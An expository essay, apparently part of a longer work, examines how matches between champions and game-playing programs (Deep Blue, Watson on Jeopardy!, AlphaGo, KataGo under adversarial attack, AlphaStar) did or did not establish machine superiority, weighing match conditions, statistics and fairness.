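Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over twenty days that autumn. He wanted an independent organiser, all the prize money to go to the winner, and, before the match, the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. Ten games would not have been much more conclusive than six, because by the same calculation, the chance of a player rated 100 points lower winning the match falls only from about 10% to 6%. The independent organiser and the logs would have been more useful, because they dealt with the main complaints about the conditions.

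Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* quoted Hoane's reply that "There are a lot of great chess players." Deep Blue played neither Kasparov again nor anyone else. In August, Peterson reported that researchers were also keen to see the machine play Kasparov and other opponents so that they could evaluate it in more detail. Keene's *Blue funk* (1997) reported that by October IBM had turned Kasparov down and retired Deep Blue from chess. A spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on."

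The comparison with climbing a mountain is poor, because another match could have changed people's opinion of IBM's win, whereas nothing that happens later changes the fact that a climber reached the summit. IBM had good reason to avoid another match. Schaeffer and Plaat reported IBM's estimate that the rematch had brought $500 million of free publicity, and its share price had risen by more than $10. If the two sides were equally strong, IBM had about a 39% chance of losing a third match of the same length, and another win would have added much less than the first. DeepMind likewise retired its Go program AlphaGo from competition after a victory.

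Ensmenger's statement that IBM took the machine apart straight after the match is probably wrong. Keene wrote that IBM had given it new work analysing financial and medical data, and it seems to have stayed in operation for several years, though it no longer played chess.

IBM refused a rematch in 1997, but by Hsu's account Kasparov prevented a later match with a successor to its machine. Hsu left IBM in 1999, and *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes a talk in which he sought private backing for a chess card that would fit in an ordinary PC and play Kasparov. He put his chances of winning at better than even. In January 2000 he published an open letter about his efforts to arrange the match. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000), a newspaper chess column, reported from the letter that Kasparov had in effect backed away from his own challenge.

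### What settled the question

Later matches used other programs, running on computers that people could buy. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier, drew an eight-game match 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior early in 2003, and 2–2 with a version of Fritz that November.

The rules for the Deep Junior match look like a response to the complaints of 1997. FIDE's *New York Sports Commission Endorses Man vs Machine* (2003) says that the federation sanctioned the event, and ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) printed the terms:

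- Kasparov received a working copy of the program as it stood in its latest official competition or six months before the match, whichever was more recent.
- The operator had to give the arbiter the log as soon as possible after each game, preferably within 30 minutes. It had to be detailed enough for a committee of experts to follow the machine's search.
- The arbiter also received a copy of the program that had played the game, so that officials could recreate a disputed position.
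- The operator could offer a draw only if the program itself rated the position as roughly level or was repeating moves.

The logs stayed confidential, and the programmers could still make any changes between games. But a player who suspected human help could now ask someone independent who was able to check.

In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, by 4–2 in Bonn. It ran on a personal computer and examined about eight million positions a second, roughly one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. This was another short match, and Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Under the coin model, a program exactly as good as the champion would win by at least that margin 19% of the time.

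The score in Bonn was therefore not decisive by itself, but it was convincing because anyone could buy the program and test it in as many games as they liked. Programs also kept improving, until their lead over human players was so wide that the length of a match no longer mattered. With a gap of 400 rating points, the weaker player would win about one six-game match in 37,000. No reigning world champion has played a match like the one in Bonn on equal terms since.

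These later results show that computers became stronger than the best human players, but not whether Deep Blue ever did, because other programs beat the later champions. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history page, accurately describes the machine as the first to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls. That was the prize criterion, and Deep Blue met it under rules that Kasparov had accepted. The page also calls the one-point win a "resounding victory", which the score does not support. Over the twelve games of the two matches, Kasparov finished ahead by 6½ to 5½.

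## Jeopardy: a company target and a television contest

After Deep Blue, IBM looked for another public contest, and in 2007 it began work on one with two criteria for success. The company wanted its program, Watson, to beat the best players of Jeopardy!, an American quiz show, in a televised game. Its engineers aimed for a target region on a graph, and they could test their progress on thousands of old clues every two weeks.

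In Jeopardy!, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject. When the host finishes reading a clue, a light comes on, and the first player to press a handheld buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles. Only the player who uncovers a Daily Double may answer it, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which all the players bet. Many clues depend on wordplay. In a category called Rhyme Time, for example, the answer to "It's where Pele stores his ball" is "soccer locker".

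### The winners cloud

A player who answers everything will lose money on wrong answers, so Watson had to estimate how likely each of its answers was to be right. The engineers' graph therefore had two axes. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) defines one, percent answered, as the share of clues the system chooses to answer, and the other, precision, as the share of those answers that are right. Raising the confidence the system needs before it answers normally lowers percent answered and raises precision, so each version of Watson traces a curve.

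The paper illustrates this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 of 100 clues right if they answered them all. The first system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answers only the 50 clues with the highest scores, it gets all 40 right answers, and its precision is 80%. The second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision is 40% however many clues it attempts.

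IBM then added human performance to the graph, with one dot for the winner of each of nearly 2,000 past games. The team called these dots the winners cloud. It was centred on players who had answered 40–50% of the clues with 85–95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues with 92% precision. The team estimated that a machine would need to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less.

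| Date | System | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | IBM's existing question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation | 47% on the 5% of clues it was surest of, 13% on all clues |
| End of 2008 | Watson | About 70% when answering 70% of clues |
| 2010 | Watson | About 85% when answering 70% of clues |

Based on the 2010 result, Watson would attempt 21 clues on a board of 30, getting about 18 right and three wrong. The 2006 system would get about four right and 26 wrong if it had to answer all 30.

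Most of the gain came from combining many methods. Watson's software, DeepQA, generated several hundred possible answers to a clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence for the best of them. A model trained on old clues determined the weight of each score. For a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple text search favoured Bolivia, because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile. Scores for geography and for the reliability of the sources put Argentina ahead. Processing a clue took two hours on one processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 cores to cut the time to a few seconds.

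The graph was a well-designed test of question answering. Project leader David Ferrucci later wrote that drawing the test clues at random from past games kept the engineers from favouring clues they thought Watson could answer. A colleague who sorted the clues by date found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues more playful. A handful of televised games would have been unlikely to reveal this difference.

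The comparison with people favored Watson, because a past winner's dot counts only the clues on which that player beat two opponents to the buzzer, while Watson's curve counts every clue it would have tried to answer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the ten players with the most wins tried to answer 85.5% of clues, with a precision of 91.5%. By that measure, the best players were still well ahead of Watson's 2010 curve, even though the curve had reached the cloud of winners' dots.

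### More than a hundred practice games

Between October 2009 and the end of 2010, Watson played former contestants in a replica studio at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. The show's producers supplied clues from episodes they had taped but not yet broadcast, so no contestant could have seen them. IBM paid $1,000 for a win and $250 for second place.

| Series | Opponents | Games | Watson first | Second | Third |
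|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 to March 2010 | Players with no more than three appearances on the show | 73 | 47 (64%) | 15 | 11 |
| Autumn 2010 | Finalists and semi-finalists from the annual Tournament of Champions | 55 | 39 (71%) | 8 | 8 |

IBM had to argue for the second series. McKinsey, a former contestant who won all three of his practice games, writes in *Changing the game* that the show at first chose to hold Watson back by giving it weaker opponents. Baker, who wrote a book on the project, says in *What's up with Watson?*, a reply to readers, that IBM wanted a scientific record of how Watson did against strong players, which would also give the company something to show if Watson lost on television.

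Ferrucci and colleagues wrote before the match that a few games would be poor evidence of how well Watson answered questions, because one large bet on a Daily Double can decide a game. A machine only as good as each of its two opponents would have had a one-in-three chance of winning the televised match, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning at least 39 games out of 55. Even a program that wins 71% of its games loses nearly three in ten. In *David Ferrucci*, an AI Podcast interview, Ferrucci recalled knowing that the project could be "a huge technical success" and still lose the one game that people would watch.

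The public heard little about this evidence beforehand. *IBM computer taking on 'Jeopardy!' champs for $1M* (Fitzgerald, 2011) reported in January that IBM would not say how Watson had done in practice.

### The televised match

Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter, who had won more prize money than anyone else on the show and had beaten Jennings in an earlier tournament. Their standing was clear, whereas Schaeffer had doubted that of Robert Nealey, Samuel's opponent at checkers. The contestants played two games in January 2011, with the combined score deciding the winner, and the show broadcast them over three evenings in February.

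IBM hosted the match because moving the hardware was risky, but the show kept control of the game, and one of its employees operated the light that opened the buzzers. The show's interests also differed from IBM's because, as Baker points out, a machine certain to win would have made tedious television. But the programme also carried films explaining Watson to viewers, which Broadcasting & Cable's *Resistance Is Futile* describes as a first for the show.

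IBM and the producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue. The first was clues that depended on a picture, video or sound. *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010), a post by a member of the IBM team, compares this with the adjustments the show makes for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. The second was clues in any category that the host has to explain aloud. In one example, players had to split a word into two postal abbreviations, so that "Vain" gave Virginia and Indiana. The comparison with disabled contestants fits these clues less well, because the difficulty is in following a new instruction, which IBM could have sent to Watson as text.

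Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board, and had until the host finished reading to work out an answer. It had no speech recognition, so it could not hear its opponents' wrong answers. One of its developers told The Four Hundred (2011) that parsing clues, finding answers and planning bets were hard enough without adding speech recognition.

Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Watson's best-known mistake came in the first game's Final Jeopardy, where it answered "Toronto" in a category on US cities. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by Ferrucci, gives its confidence as 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, the right answer. Watson would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer.

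### Did the buzzer decide it?

Jennings wrote afterwards that he could not "buzz in with perfect timing whenever I know an answer" (quoted in TheWrap's *What ‘Jeopardy’ Champ Ken Jennings Learned From Watson*). Top players often know the answer to the same clue, and the fastest on the buzzer gets to give it.

The show had raised this before the match and, after a dispute, made IBM build a mechanical thumb that pressed an ordinary buzzer. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while people had to watch for the light or guess when the host would finish. Anyone who pressed too early was locked out for half a second. Gondek replied that good players do anticipate the light, whereas Watson could only react to it, so people "can and do" beat its best time. He added that Watson sometimes had no answer ready.

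People sometimes beat Watson to the buzzer, but not often. Tesauro and colleagues estimated from demonstrations and practice games how often Watson won when other players were also trying to buzz in. The figure was about 80% against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against players at the level of Jennings and Rutter. Three equally fast players would each win 33% of the time.

A rough calculation with IBM's figures shows how much this mattered. It assumes that Watson tries to answer 70% of clues, as on the 2010 graph, that each opponent tries to answer 85.5%, and that the players decide independently. At least one opponent then competes with Watson on 98% of the clues Watson tries to answer.

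| Buzzer speed | Clues Watson answers first | Clues each opponent answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Watson wins 70% of contested races | 49% | 25% |
| All three equally fast | 27% | 36% |

Watson would answer about twice as many clues as either opponent with its actual buzzing ability, but fewer than either with average buzzing ability. The exact figures are uncertain because Watson may have improved between the 2010 graph and the match, but a modest improvement would not eliminate such a large difference.

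Daily Doubles support the same conclusion, because players don't race to the buzzer on them. Tesauro and colleagues put the accuracy of the ten best players on these clues at 80.5%. In IBM's betting model, Watson's estimated accuracy reached only 75% even when it had already answered four clues in the category correctly. Betting and clue selection also helped Watson win. In IBM's simulations, it won 50% of games with simple rules for these decisions and 70% with the advanced methods it used.

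Watson's speed on the buzzer would have been worthless without good answers, since a fast player who is usually wrong loses money quickly. Speed also matters in games between people. Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011) quotes Jennings as saying that the fastest thumb wins more of those games than "the fastest brain". DeepMind later limited how fast its StarCraft II program could act, but nobody slowed Watson's buzzing to human speed. Watson was the better Jeopardy! player under the rules both sides had accepted. Ferrucci went further, writing that it had been better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions, but IBM's own estimates suggest the opposite.

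### From the quiz to the clinic

IBM said before the match that winning was not the main prize, and that the technology could speed up medical diagnosis and legal research. In slides also called *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010) added technical support, business intelligence and government to the list.

The best evidence for such a transfer came from the Text Retrieval Conference questions, a standard test for question-answering systems. In 2008 DeepQA answered about 35% of them correctly. After the team added components for that test and retrained the model that ranked the answers, it got more than 60% right. By 2010 the figures were 51% before adaptation and 67% after. The design could therefore move to a new set of questions, but it needed retraining, and both tests consisted mostly of short factual questions with agreed answers.

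IBM's first medical trial ran the Jeopardy! system on 188 questions from a quiz for doctors, one of which asked for the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. Ferrucci's slides present this as a beginning and set out a path from single questions to a patient's entire medical record. Moving to medical records is a much bigger step than moving from one quiz to another, because Watson's confidence estimates were trained on thousands of old clues with known answers, and a medical record often doesn't show which treatment would have been best.

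According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Watson (computer)*, IBM announced in February 2013 that Watson's first commercial use would be in decisions about lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, with the insurer WellPoint. Nedeff, a historian of game shows, describes a later test at the University of North Carolina on the records of 1,000 cancer patients. Watson recommended the same treatment as the doctors in 99% of cases and found further options in 30%. Neither figure measures whether following Watson's advice would have improved patients' outcomes.

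The medical business fell short of IBM's predictions. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas halted its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold its health division's data and analytics business to an investment firm.

IBM's history page *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* says that "the underlying technology" went on to help organisations in many industries, and that about 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson. But IBM has applied the name to a range of products. In one of the page's examples, a company used Watson's computer vision to measure water use from satellite and aerial images, although the Watson that won on television could not process images.

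## Go: successive opponents and what their defeats did not test

On January 27, 2016, DeepMind said it had "mastered Go", six weeks before its program, AlphaGo, first played one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind kept arranging matches against stronger opponents until May 2017, and each result made the claim more credible. But the matches tested only whether AlphaGo could beat strong players who were trying to play good Go. Researchers later trained programs purely to exploit the weaknesses of a Go program similar to AlphaGo. These programs won almost every game against it, though they played so badly that amateurs could beat them.

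In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game has far too many positions for the kind of search that won at chess, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. The policy network suggested promising moves, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. DeepMind then improved it, and trained the value network, on games the program played against itself.

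| Opponent | Date and setting | Time limits | AlphaGo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games | October 2015, London, in private | One hour each, then three 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| Fan Hui, informal games | Same week | Three 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016, Seoul, broadcast live | Two hours each, then three 60-second periods | 4–1 |
| Leading professionals, who did not know they were playing AlphaGo | December 2016 to January 2017, online | Fast games | 60–0 |
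| Ke Jie | May 2017, Wuzhen, China | Full-length games | 3–0 |

### Fan Hui and the early declaration

Fan Hui had won the previous three European championships. DeepMind invited him to play at its London office, where an official of the British Go Association refereed. According to the Nature paper on AlphaGo (Silver 2016), Fan chose the time limits, and both sides agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. DeepMind did not make the result public until January.

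Under that agreement, 5–0 is the correct match score, but the informal games are also evidence about AlphaGo's strength. Fan won two of them, although fast games tend to favour computers and he played them after each day's formal game, when he was presumably tired. The Nature paper gives both scores and uses all ten games to estimate Fan's rating relative to the programs. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, mentioned only the 5–0 score in the company's public announcement.

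In that announcement, *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016), he wrote that DeepMind had "mastered Go and thus achieved one of the grand challenges of AI". He also described the team's goal as beating the best human players, and called a coming match against Lee Sedol the program's "ultimate challenge". According to the Nature paper, AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest people, but Fan held only the second of the nine professional ranks. The declaration was therefore premature by DeepMind's own goal. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, was more careful when he told other Go programmers about the result in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). He wrote that the next match would show "whether we finally have a Go program that is stronger than any human!"

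Outside experts also thought the main test was still to come. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the checkers project, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that AlphaGo's win over the European champion was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". He wanted to see it play someone from "the true top echelon". He would have bet on Lee, because experience had mattered a lot in chess and checkers and AlphaGo had little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell was unsure what to make of the win, since the best players were Asian.

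DeepMind's later figures support the sceptics. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that played Lee. At that gap of 595 points, the older version would win about three games in a hundred against the newer one. DeepMind had placed the older version among the strongest players, but it was much weaker than the version Lee later beat once.

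### Lee Sedol

DeepMind published the terms of the Seoul match in advance: five games whatever the score, no handicap, and $1 million for the winner. Unlike the games against Fan, these were live, so DeepMind could not have hidden a defeat. Lee had won 18 world titles, and *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) quotes him as saying before the match, "I am confident that I can win."

AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee played an unexpected 78th move, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. AlphaGo won the fifth game. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a day-by-day account of the match, describes that game as close until the very end.

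DeepMind's statement afterwards was more restrained than the one in January. On Google's blog, the company called the result a major milestone and said the score had surprised it, but added that it was still a long way from building a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told the Los Angeles Times that board games were "more or less done" (Lien and Borowiec, 2016, *AlphaGo beats human Go champ in milestone for artificial intelligence*).

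A player evenly matched with the opponent still wins at least four games out of five 18.75% of the time, so the score left some doubt about which side was stronger. The fourth game also raised the question of whether strong players could learn to beat AlphaGo with practice. Before the match, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, had told Nature that people would always know tricks his team was "not able to train against". In the replies to Huang's post, one programmer predicted that strong players would learn to beat AlphaGo if they could play it often, as weaker players had learned to beat other programs on KGS, a public Go server. Another asked whether DeepMind would put AlphaGo there. The match could not test the first programmer's prediction, because Lee needed four games to find a winning approach and then had only one more in which to try it.

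### "Master" and Ke Jie

In late December 2016, an anonymous player called Master began beating the world's best professionals in fast games online. One of them, Gu Li, offered 100,000 yuan to anyone who could defeat it. DeepMind announced nothing until January 4, 2017, when Hassabis revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo and called the games "unofficial" tests to check that it was working. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) carried his statement, in which he also promised official full-length games later that year.

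Because DeepMind had kept secret that Master was its program, it could have stayed silent if Master had lost badly. The games were public, however, and Go players collected and studied the records.

DeepMind gives the final score as 60–0. According to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, some reports counted another game as a tie because the opponent's internet connection had failed. In the same article, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom said the fast pace favoured the computer, but he still expected the results to be a good guide to slower games.

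Master's 60 consecutive wins, against many of the best players alive, are much better evidence than the Seoul score. Even a program that won 95% of its games would have less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. DeepMind also tested a later version, AlphaGo Zero, against the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the Seoul time limits, and Zero won 100–0. That result shows how quickly the programs were improving, but it is weaker evidence of how well Zero would play against people, because one program can beat another by exploiting its particular mistakes.

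The remaining test was a slow, official match against 19-year-old Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo secured the three-game match by winning the first two games, after which Ke said that it had played almost like a human the year before but now played "like the God of Go". Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reports that he had already decided never to play against AI again. TechSpot confirms that AlphaGo also won the third game. DeepMind had now clearly met its goal of beating the best human players, sixteen months after saying that it had mastered the game.

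### The retirement

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition the same week. In *AlphaGo's next move* (2017), Hassabis and Silver called the event "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program" and said the team would move on to other grand challenges, such as helping scientists find cures for diseases. They released 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. They also promised a final paper and a teaching tool to show how AlphaGo assessed positions, but did not release the program.

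The reason they gave makes sense if the aim is to beat people, because no higher-ranked player was left, but it does not apply to finding the program's weaknesses. In the matches listed above, people played 78 games against versions of AlphaGo and won three. Nobody outside DeepMind could now find out whether Lee's win had exposed a flaw that others could use repeatedly, or how AlphaGo would respond to thousands of games of deliberately strange play. By contrast, chess players could test Deep Fritz at home, and OpenAI later let the public try to exploit its Dota 2 program.

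Unlike IBM with Deep Blue, DeepMind published its methods in enough detail for others to copy them. Hassabis and Silver said they hoped other developers would "pick up the baton". Several did, and outsiders could examine the resulting programs as closely as they liked.

### Beating champions and being hard to beat

A program's average-case strength is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against whichever opponent suits it least. Matches with champions measure the first. Game theorists measure the second by a quantity called exploitability. Suppose the program follows strategy *s*, and write *u*(*t*, *s*) for the average result of an opponent who follows strategy *t* against it. Then

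exploitability of *s* = max over all *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*) − *v*,

where *v* is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In other words, exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain from the program's mistakes.

A program that follows the checkers proof from the starting position has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a program that plays full-sized Go, which has around 10^172 positions, far more than checkers. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) lists earlier solutions for the 5×5 board and for most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board. It adds that the published values for empty boards cannot be reproduced from public material.

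Researchers can still show that a program's exploitability is high by finding one opponent that beats it. Champions are not ideal for this because they look for moves that are good against anyone. There was also reason to expect such an opponent to be hard to find, because a program that trains against itself always faces an opponent trained to take advantage of its errors, and in idealised versions of this process it ends up with a strategy that nobody can exploit.

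### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for such an opponent. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses training methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. The researchers trained a network from scratch against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead, but it could not read or change that network's internal values. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved, and then gave KataGo more time to search.

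The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. These wins are weak evidence of Go skill, because they relied on the strict scoring rules that computer programs use. The researchers then blocked the trick, and the attacker lost all of its next thousand games.

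A second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a real weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
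| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps. Extra search reduces the problem but is not a practical solution, because ten million steps would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

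The attacker was a poor player. The researchers put it on KGS for a month, and even novices could beat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise describes such attackers as easy for amateurs to defeat. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Ranking players by strength assumes that such circles are rare among good players.

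People could use the strategy without training for months against a frozen copy of an opponent and consulting its network, which no champion has the chance to do. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a leading KataGo bot on KGS, whose operator had no connection with the researchers. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the method to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

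Nobody ran these tests on AlphaGo itself. The closest case is an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 search steps a move. AlphaGo Zero probably shared the weakness, since many similar programs did. This is less certain for the versions that played Lee and Ke, because they had also learned from human games.

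Releasing AlphaGo might not have exposed the flaw quickly either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited the flaw until a program built for the purpose found it, although people could easily copy the method once they had seen it.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with the dangerous ring. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a version using just 32 search steps a move. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps a move.

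Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer to see whether the old design caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

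| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used variations on the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, but won less often when KataGo searched further.

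The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, Go should have been an easy place for defences to succeed, because the programs play far better than people, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and a person can explain to a novice how to avoid the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness persists because each program trains against an identical opponent. Both sides then misjudge the same positions, and neither exploits the other's mistakes.

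"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" reports that protecting a program against any one known attack takes little computing power, and suggests that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. Building that collection is difficult because, in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

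## StarCraft II and Dota 2: limits on the machine and on the game

In chess and Go, players take turns, and it makes no difference who moves the pieces. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, for example. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are real-time video games, in which both sides act continuously. A program that gives orders faster, aims them more precisely or sees more of the map at once can win without making better decisions. What a win means therefore depends heavily on the conditions. DeepMind eventually played the full game of StarCraft II and put limits on its program. OpenAI slowed its program's reactions but mainly simplified Dota 2.

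### What a fair match would require

AlphaStar, as DeepMind described it in January 2019, differed from a human player in all seven of the respects that Canaan and colleagues list.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | A person sees one screen's worth of the map, while the program received a list of all visible units and their properties |
| Output | A person works a mouse and keyboard, while the program sent commands straight to the game and never misclicked |
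| Experience | Some versions of the program had played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II |
| Knowledge | The program began by imitating a large collection of human games |
| Computing power | DeepMind trained each version on 16 of Google's specialised AI chips |
| Psychology | Only the human player gets nervous or tired |
| Common sense | Only the human player knows from ordinary life what walls and soldiers are for |

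Input and output matter far more in video games than in board games. One way to reduce the program's advantage is to make it play from the pixels on the screen, but Canaan and colleagues point out that it could still judge distances between objects better than a person can. A stricter critic might also demand that a robot hand move a real mouse, but then nobody could study strategy in these games until other researchers had solved computer vision and robotics.

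Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness is unattainable. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues wrote in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. Developers therefore have to decide which advantages would change the meaning of the result. There is a precedent in robot football, where one proposed set of rules bars robots from running much faster than people, so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at football.

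Some engineers see no need for such limits. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who welcomed AlphaStar's use of its speed because AI research is supposed to solve practical problems and speed helps. That is a good reason to build fast programs, but DeepMind said that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, and nobody can test that claim without controlling for speed.

### Ten wins and one loss

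On January 24, 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each in private matches the month before. The players were Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, whom DeepMind called one of the world's strongest players. DeepMind said the matches took place "without any game restrictions". The rules were standard, but the matches covered only a small part of the game. StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and professionals tend to specialise in one. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally plays Zerg. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that the players also faced a different version of the program in each game, so they could not learn one version's habits and exploit them in the next game.

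StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the program look slower than its opponents. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

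An average says little about speed in battles, which may last only seconds and often decide the game. DeepMind had capped the program at 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second cap works out as

600 × 5/60 = 50 actions.

The cap did not require those actions to be spread out. A program could take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then do nothing for four seconds. It could repeat the burst every ten seconds without breaking any of the four caps, and its average would be only 300 APM. AlphaStar needed about 50 milliseconds to calculate an action, so its practical limit was probably nearer 20 actions a second, which is still 1,200 APM with no misclicks.

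Korzekwa, who studied the matches for the research group AI Impacts, looked at what each side did in its fastest five seconds. In the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa had the higher peak, 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which probably had little effect on the game. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

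Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle but usually only 200 to 350 in battle, where he found no clear case above about 450. In its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's peak in battle was never much below 500. Korzekwa said he was not an expert at the game and had judged by eye what counted as a battle, but the gap is wide enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the result. MaNa attributed his defeats mainly to AlphaStar's control of its units.

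DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The raw interface gave AlphaStar the details of every visible unit at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. After the matches, DeepMind trained a version that also had to move a camera, and it was almost as strong in internal ratings. This is some evidence that the wins did not depend on seeing everything at once, although the ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, not people. The comparison does not show whether click rate mattered, because DeepMind did not report slowing either version down.

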